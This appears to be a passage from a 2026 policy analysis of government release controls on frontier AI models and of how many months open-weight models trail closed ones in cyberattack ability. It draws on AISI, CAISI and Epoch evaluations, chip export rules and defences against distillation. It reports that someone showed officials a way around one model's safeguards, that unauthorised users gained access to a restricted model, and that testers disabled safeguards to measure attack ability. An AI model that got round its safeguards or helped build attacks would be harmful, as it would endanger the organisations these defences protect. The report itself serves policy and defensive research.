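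Three days later, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) says the memorandum aims to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies and to better protect advanced models from foreign theft. Ondrejka's *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026) says it also calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it. Ondrejka's company sells AI planning software to the military and has a declared interest in the range. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) highlights a provision requiring agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. This provision puts pressure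 on developers that want government contracts, but it gives officials no direct power over releases.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It sent Anthropic a letter, without warning, requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

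The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon had reportedly shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a workaround. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little evidence to check either account.

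The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also assumed that letting someone use a model exports it. But Fable users see the model's answers, not its weights, and Commerce's 2016 guidance indicated that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Commerce could argue that users can extract the model's abilities from its answers through distillation. The essay responds that the rules don't treat showing compiled code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

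In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority more plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks, and some of a model's answers might qualify. That would support controls on dangerous answers, but to ban all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

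Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of US companies and agencies, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including actively looking for security problems.

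The Commerce Department couldn't easily have used the same power against open-weight models. The export regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June, at the government's request, it opened the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The executive order's framework wasn't due until August, so the government made the request and gave its approval before there was an agreed procedure.

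### China's draft controls and the Paris Call

US measures can't stop Chinese developers from publishing their models, so China's own rules matter a lot for open weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that China already requires a security assessment and an official filing before a company offers an AI service to the public. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, which they take as proof that an industry can move fast even with review before release. However, these rules haven't kept hacking ability restricted. While they were in force, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks.

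On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API. The US Commerce Department had tried to control that kind of access in June. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

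The licensing rules will not be binding until China adopts a final list. In the meantime, according to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The controls could eventually let officials examine a new open-weight model before its developer publishes it, depending on how officials treat online publication and how much the simplified licence requires. Weights that are already public, including those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would stay available.

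Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory that decided outside testing wasn't appropriate for a particular model could release the model without it and still claim to have kept its promise.

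### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the American steps amount to licensing, even though the executive order says they do not. In practice, the administration sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and tells the company when it may release it. OpenAI's agreement to delay GPT-5.6 was formally voluntary, but it came two weeks after the export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for every customer.

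The think tank objects most to the secrecy. Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to see it. Adam Conner wrote both pieces, so the second adds newer facts more than an independent opinion. In one of his hypothetical examples, an administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Conner offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if the rules were unpublished.

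*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the newsletter Transformer, calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that approval depended at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety. Some evidence supports this suspicion, as the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But officials did hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which suggests they were worried about more than one company.

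Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order also pushed foreign customers towards Chinese open-weight models by showing that the US government could cut off American ones overnight. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. Z.ai must have built the model long before the order, so the order is a much better explanation for the marketing than for the release. But if customers do switch to Chinese models, the US government will have less power to restrict what they use.

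Some people who share these complaints still want the government to be able to restrict releases. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped*, thinks the executive order provides the framework for a workable system but criticises Trump for not making it mandatory. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. He would apply these protections to restrictions on open-weight models too. Even on the day it had to switch off its models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

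They disagree more about what to do until Congress acts, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a major AI law unlikely in 2026. Mistakes made under improvised release controls can at least be corrected. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the public less than a month after its limited release. But release controls are least needed for closed models, because their developers can withdraw them. None of the American measures required a developer to get approval before publishing weights.

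## How long the gap lasts

Early access for defenders, pre-release reviews and new laws all have to fit into the time before somebody publishes an open-weight equivalent. Most measurements from 2026 put that time at two to seven months. The range is wide because researchers tested different abilities and measured from different starting points.

### How researchers count the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take a new open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored as well on the same tests, and count the time between the two releases. If an open-weight model from June matches the scores of a closed model from February, the lag is four months. More generally, if *C*(*t*) and *O*(*t*) are the best scores that any closed model and any open-weight model had reached by date *t*, the lag on that date is *t* − *s*, where *s* is the first date on which *C*(*s*) ≥ *O*(*t*).

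The lag falls when a better open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) therefore gives two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on an index that combines many general tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

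A small difference in score can also change the measured gap by months. On Epoch AI's general index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than eight months earlier. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could have matched either model.

### The British tests of July 2026

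The most detailed public measurement of the gap in hacking ability is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

It began with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. V4-Pro, from April, was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, places V4-Pro between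 Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 based on the same chart, which would make its lag longer than five months.

AISI then tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and needs 32 steps to complete the attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new.

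AISI combined these results into a lag of four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months. The lag seems to have shrunk, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models. AISI also trusts the network result less than the short-task results, because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

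### What the open-weight models cost to run

The same study found that the open-weight models were much cheaper to use. A network attack that used its full allowance of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

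The price difference has continued with newer models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the model, a fifth of what Anthropic charged for Mythos 5 at launch.

Low prices partly make up for low reliability, because an attacker can try again. If a model completes an attack once in ten runs and the runs are independent, seven runs give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. On a real network, defenders might notice the failed attempts. AISI's test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the number of successful runs there makes an unreliable model look more useful than it would be against a closely monitored target.

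### Other measurements

The US government's testers reached a similar result with different tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model, so that models can be placed on one scale even if they took different tests. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time.

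Two weeks later, the British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while two closed models had done so in six and seven runs.

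Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading US models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the overall scores as 76% for the US models, 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but had no confirmed successes on the company's hardest set.

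Epoch AI keeps separate indexes for general ability and for hacking. On the general index, open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On the hacking index, the best open-weight model in mid-October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which rates models by how long the hacking tasks they can complete would take a human expert, found a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model.

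| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it equals | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | Best closed models | 6–10 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Hacking | GLM-5 | Best closed models | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
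| AISI, July 2026 | Network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Network attack | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best since January 2026 | Best closed models | 4 months on average |
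| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 2 months at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | Fable 5 | 6 months at release |

Amazon Ergo was the best US open-weight model on Raschka's index, so the best Chinese one was about three months ahead. Some estimates fall outside the table's range. For example, Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says the lag has generally been 6 to 18 months throughout the history of open models.

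All these figures measure the time until anyone could download the weights. Running a model at home may take longer to become possible, since the largest models need several data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. Most criminals can rent bigger machines, so the download dates are a better guide to misuse.

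### Why the figures differ

Lags tend to be longer on long tasks than on short ones. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a 32-step task in 72% of runs, but at 95% per step it will complete only 19%. Two models can therefore perform almost equally well on single steps and very differently on a full attack. GLM-5.2's results fit this pattern, with a lag of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on the network.

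The measured gap also depends on the test. A developer can train a model on a public test, or on similar material, and raise its score without making it equally good at other work. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with private questions. CAISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private programming test.

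The lag does not show up on easy tests. By June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about level with the leading closed models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, scoring 91.4% against 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. But on ExploitBench, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 and Mythos Preview 57.

Testers also have to decide how hard to work at drawing out a model's ability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* first found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. Rerunning its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens raised the figure to 10.5 hours. Recent models had been doubling their task length every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, longer than the lag of most open-weight models. A comparison is fair only if both models get the same budget and equally good tools. According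 to 4o4 AI, the study included 291 new tasks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times, which are estimates.

AISI thinks its July tests slightly understated what the open-weight models could do, because it didn't tune its set-up for them. The real lag may therefore be shorter than the measured one for a skilled attacker, who can do that tuning after the release.

Restricted models cause a larger discrepancy. Raschka measures the gap from the date a closed model becomes available to the public, so his method excludes the restricted Mythos Preview. It shows how far open-weight models trail the products anyone can buy, which is useful for a business choosing between them. A hospital preparing for new attacks needs to measure from when the capability first existed, which gives a longer gap.

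Even the first announcement comes after a period of internal use, which lasted several weeks for Mythos Preview. Followers have a similar delay between finishing a model and publishing it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates Z.ai's announcement of that model to 14 August, about a month before the weights were public. If leaders and followers wait equally long, release dates give the right lag. But if a leader starts holding models back for safety reasons, followers will look closer than they are.

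### Matching Mythos Preview

In July 2026, no open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high on ExploitBench, and it solved 39% of CAISI's collection of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 66% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap in one respect by completing "The Last Ones", though only once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, less than four months earlier, in April.

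Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level, matching Mythos 5 in the tests that AISI published on 8 December. The three networks in those tests had stronger security than "The Last Ones". One, "Doing Life", imitates a small company that follows basic security advice, with patched machines and real-time antivirus software. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports three complete attacks in ten attempts for Kimi K3.1 Pro and two in ten for Mythos 5.

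With ten runs each, the difference between three and two successes is too small to show that either model is better, since three in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The match is more convincing because it held on all three networks. The conditions were also fair. According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), both models had the same tools, and AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot supplied it and refused nothing. It cost about $42 per successful run.

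AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer model, rather than with Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 is unlikely to be worse than Mythos Preview at attacking networks, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably caught up with both. The length of the gap then depends on which dates one chooses.

| Start of the count | To Kimi K3.1 Pro's paid release, 23 October | To its open weights, 4 November |
|---|---|---|
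| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | 6.5 months | 6.9 months |
| Mythos 5 released, 9 June | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |

For attacks on company networks, the gap that opened with Mythos Preview therefore lasted almost seven months, or somewhat longer if Anthropic's internal use counts. This is the best measurement of a gap so far, because it tracks the same dangerous capability from a restricted model to one that anyone could download.

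There is less evidence about writing exploits, the skill in which Kimi K3 had been weakest. Open-weight models have improved since July. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. The result shows that an open-weight model could by then produce complete browser attacks. It doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, because ExploitBench, which also gives the model a patch to work from, uses a different browser.

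Meanwhile, closed models had improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the network in every completed run. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a second gap was already more than three months old when AISI confirmed that the first had closed.

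### Why a past lag doesn't predict the next one

In July, AISI warned against adding four to seven months to a new closed model's release date to forecast when open-weight models would match it. Its estimate of the gap came from open-weight models that matched the closed frontier of February or earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. The estimate therefore couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps, or when.

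A lag can only be measured for a level that followers have already reached. For example, Epoch AI's figures of a four-month lag and an average difference of eight points imply progress of about two points a month. If a closed model appeared 12 points above the previous best, open-weight models would be 20 points behind and would need ten months to catch up at that rate. Yet on the day of the jump, the measured lag would still be four months, because the best open-weight model would still equal the closed model of four months earlier. The lag would then grow month by month, and nobody could tell how long it would get until a follower reached the new level.

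Followers can also improve suddenly. Kimi K3 reached barely half of the steps in "The Last Ones" in July, and three months later its successor equalled Mythos 5 on harder networks. Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 in two months by training its existing base model further. A forecast that assumed steady progress of two points a month would have missed both improvements.

The simple forecast was right for Mythos Preview. Four to seven months from 7 April ran from early August to early November, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared three days before the end of that range. A hospital that had planned for the middle of the range would have been ready in time, but one that had planned for the full seven months would have finished just too late. The same calculation gives January to April 2027 for GPT-6 Astra. One success is not much reason to trust the method, so defenders who must not be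 late should prepare for the early end of the range.

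## What can lengthen the gap

The forecast that open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027 is based on followers keeping their usual pace. Governments and leading developers can try to slow followers by limiting their access to chips, stopping them from training on leaders' outputs and protecting leaders' weights from theft. Followers can also hold back their own models, by choice or because a government makes them. The estimated delays range from about two weeks to about seven months, and chip controls cause the longest.

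### Chips

US export controls limit how many advanced AI chips Chinese companies can buy. A developer with fewer chips needs longer for each training run and can try fewer ideas between runs. In April 2026, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the US advantage in compute at about ten times and estimated that this gave American models a lead of about seven months. It quotes Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

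A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and a follower always has 1/*k* as much. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after log(*k*)/log(*g*) years. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If algorithms improve threefold to tenfold a year, *g* is between 15 and 50.

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if *g* = 50 | Lag if *g* = 15 |
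|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.9 months | 7.1 months |
| 10 times | 7.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 20 times | 9.2 months | 13.3 months |
| 100 times | 14.1 months | 20.4 months |

Halving a follower's compute adds two or three months to its lag, but doubling a seven-month lag requires the leader to have 100 times the follower's compute instead of ten times. The calculation assumes that the follower trains as efficiently as the leader. The lag will be shorter if the follower copies the leader's outputs, and longer if it lacks the leader's secret methods.

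Chinese companies got round the controls by renting US chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. A new US rule restricted this practice on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments.

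According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed, which is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-based companies.

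At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Chinese developers can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments, but not enough to train a leading model. Spreading the work over many small data centres wouldn't help much, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly and the rule counts linked sites together.

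The rule could greatly slow the companies' model releases, according to people familiar with their plans. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had hoped to finish its next large model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), compared with the four to seven months that AISI measured for open-weight models in hacking.

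Doubling one company's release interval would not double the gap. Suppose a new capability appears at a random point between two Moonshot releases, and the next release matches it. Lengthening the interval from six months to twelve raises the average wait from three months to six. If three followers each released a model every six months, on evenly spaced dates, the average wait would be one month, and doubling every interval would raise it only to two. The gap would grow more if the delayed models were also weaker.

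Followers can also improve between major releases. Moonshot caught up with Mythos 5 only three months after launching Kimi K3. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai launched on 23 November, reuses an existing 750-billion-parameter model. According to the company, changes to the design let it perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. The November rule therefore seems more likely to add one to three months to the gap than six.

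The rule came too late to lengthen the gap that opened with Mythos Preview, because Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 15 days earlier. It may not lengthen the next gap much either, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Much of the burden falls on other countries. Legitimate buyers in Malaysia or Brazil now need a licence that their US-based competitors don't, and The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can buy time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. That is a serious objection to using chip controls to stay ahead permanently. It matters less here, because a few months to repair hospitals' software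 would be valuable even if China later took the lead.

### Distillation

A follower that trains on the answers of a leader's model gets some of the benefit of the leader's chips. To make this harder, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy. Anthropic also refuses to serve customers in China and screens requests to its newest models for signs of copying.

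The more the followers' progress depends on distillation, the more time these defences can gain. In a letter to US senators, Anthropic argued that advanced capabilities would not become widely available if the government dealt with distillation and enforced its chip controls better. Sayash Kapoor disputed this in June 2026, noting that the existing defences had not widened the gap between closed and open models. He also argued that American observers give Chinese developers too little credit for real improvements in training. Blocking distillation might even push these developers to innovate more.

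Kapoor also thinks followers learn a lot from seeing that something is possible. Once one developer demonstrates a reasoning model or a coding agent, others know where to put their effort. The main training techniques are widely understood, and job advertisements reveal much of what the leading companies plan to do next. Followers can also get more from a model without another large training run by improving the software around it or giving it more computing time per task. He concludes that restrictions can gain a few months at most.

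Evidence from November counts against part of his argument. One of The Business Times' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release that month. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes American developers as clamping down on methods that Chinese companies had long relied on. But the claim about GLM-5.5 comes from one anonymous person, the delay was only a month or two before the new chip rule, and the safeguards were only one cause.

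Kapoor's main conclusion has held up better. Anthropic had its defences in place when it released Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot still matched the underlying model in less than five months. Either the defences failed to stop Moonshot from copying, or Moonshot didn't need to copy much. Nobody outside the companies can tell which, but better defences could gain more time in the first case.

A developer can block distillation more thoroughly by not selling access to the model. For two months, a follower would have needed a partner's account to distill Mythos Preview. Keeping Fable 5 private might have lengthened the gap, but it would have denied everyone the model's ordinary uses in order to slow a few companies.

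The milder defences also have drawbacks. Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers harder for customers to check, and filters sometimes block honest researchers. Some US officials wanted to go further and punish alleged distillation by restricting Chinese open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks before release.

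### Protecting weights and accounts

Security helps prevent anyone from stealing the leader's weights and publishing them, which would end the gap early. It doesn't slow down followers who are developing the capability themselves. A thief who kept the weights secret would gain the capability without making it generally available, though this could still be very dangerous if the thief were a hostile state.

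Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a gap would otherwise last seven months and that each month there is a 5% chance that somebody publishes stolen weights. The chance of this happening during the gap is 30%, but the average gap falls only from seven months to about six. The average understates the value of good security, which changes nothing in most cases but in the rest prevents defenders from losing much of the time they were counting on.

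Vetted access can fail too. In April 2026, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, journalists reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had chosen every member of Project Glasswing, its small access programme. This is less serious than theft of the weights, because a developer that still controls them can close an account or block the intruder's way in once it finds out. Until then, the intruder can use the model to look for software flaws or collect its answers for distillation.

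Tighter limits on employees' access to model weights slow research. Stricter rules for partners also delay defenders, and the hospitals and small utilities that most need help are the least able to meet those rules.

### When followers hold back

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. If the predecessor was Kimi K3, launched three months before, that is roughly two weeks of progress.

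The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks and refused none of them. Hacking depends heavily on general programming and planning skills, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the missing material, much of which is public because defenders learn from it. The filtering probably helps most against people who lack the skill or patience to do this. It also makes the model slightly less useful to defenders, who need the same knowledge to test their own systems.

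Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about a month instead of changing what the model had learned. A delay like this places little burden on a developer, but a month is enough only for defenders who already have staff ready to use it.

A follower that delays publishing can lengthen the gap by no more than its lead over the next follower, because the gap ends when any developer publishes an equivalent model. If Moonshot had waited six months and Z.ai had caught up and published after two, Moonshot's delay would have lengthened the gap by only two months. Moonshot would still have borne the full commercial cost of waiting, so each follower has a reason to publish before the others do.

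### Whether China will restrict its own models

The Chinese government could remove that incentive by making all its developers wait. In July 2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted that it would. Publishing Kimi K3 made sense for a country that was behind, because the model probably lacked dangerous hacking skills and won China influence abroad. Transformer expected Chinese models to become dangerous within about six months. Beijing would then have the same reasons for caution as Washington, since criminals could use a published model to attack Chinese companies and government offices too.

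Transformer was right about the timing of the danger, as Moonshot reached the level of Mythos 5 in October. But it also expected Chinese companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models rather soon, and Moonshot published the weights of its model in November. China may still change its policy, since Reuters reported in July that it was considering limits on advanced models, and the government has since drafted its export controls. Transformer had suggested that such a change would prevent a release like Moonshot's, but it would now come too late to do so.

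China also gains more from open weights than Transformer accounts for. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares their release to Huawei's telecoms strategy. Chinese companies give the weights away, sell the products and services around them, and make foreign customers dependent on the whole package. In a July speech, Chinese president Xi Jinping reaffirmed the country's support for open-source AI and also stressed the need to deal with its risks. The government may prefer to accept some danger at home, or to ask for the kind of filtering and short delays that Moonshot and Z.ai have already tried.

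A Chinese halt would probably lengthen the gap by about three months, because the best American open-weight model was about that far behind the best Chinese one on Raschka's index of general ability. The gain would be larger if US companies also stopped. Transformer describes a rumoured US plan to speed up approval for American models that are no more capable than the leading Chinese open-weight ones. Under such a plan, a Chinese halt would also keep the capability limit for quick approval from rising. Transformer suggests that the two governments go further and agree on which capabilities neither wants to spread.

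### What the law can reach

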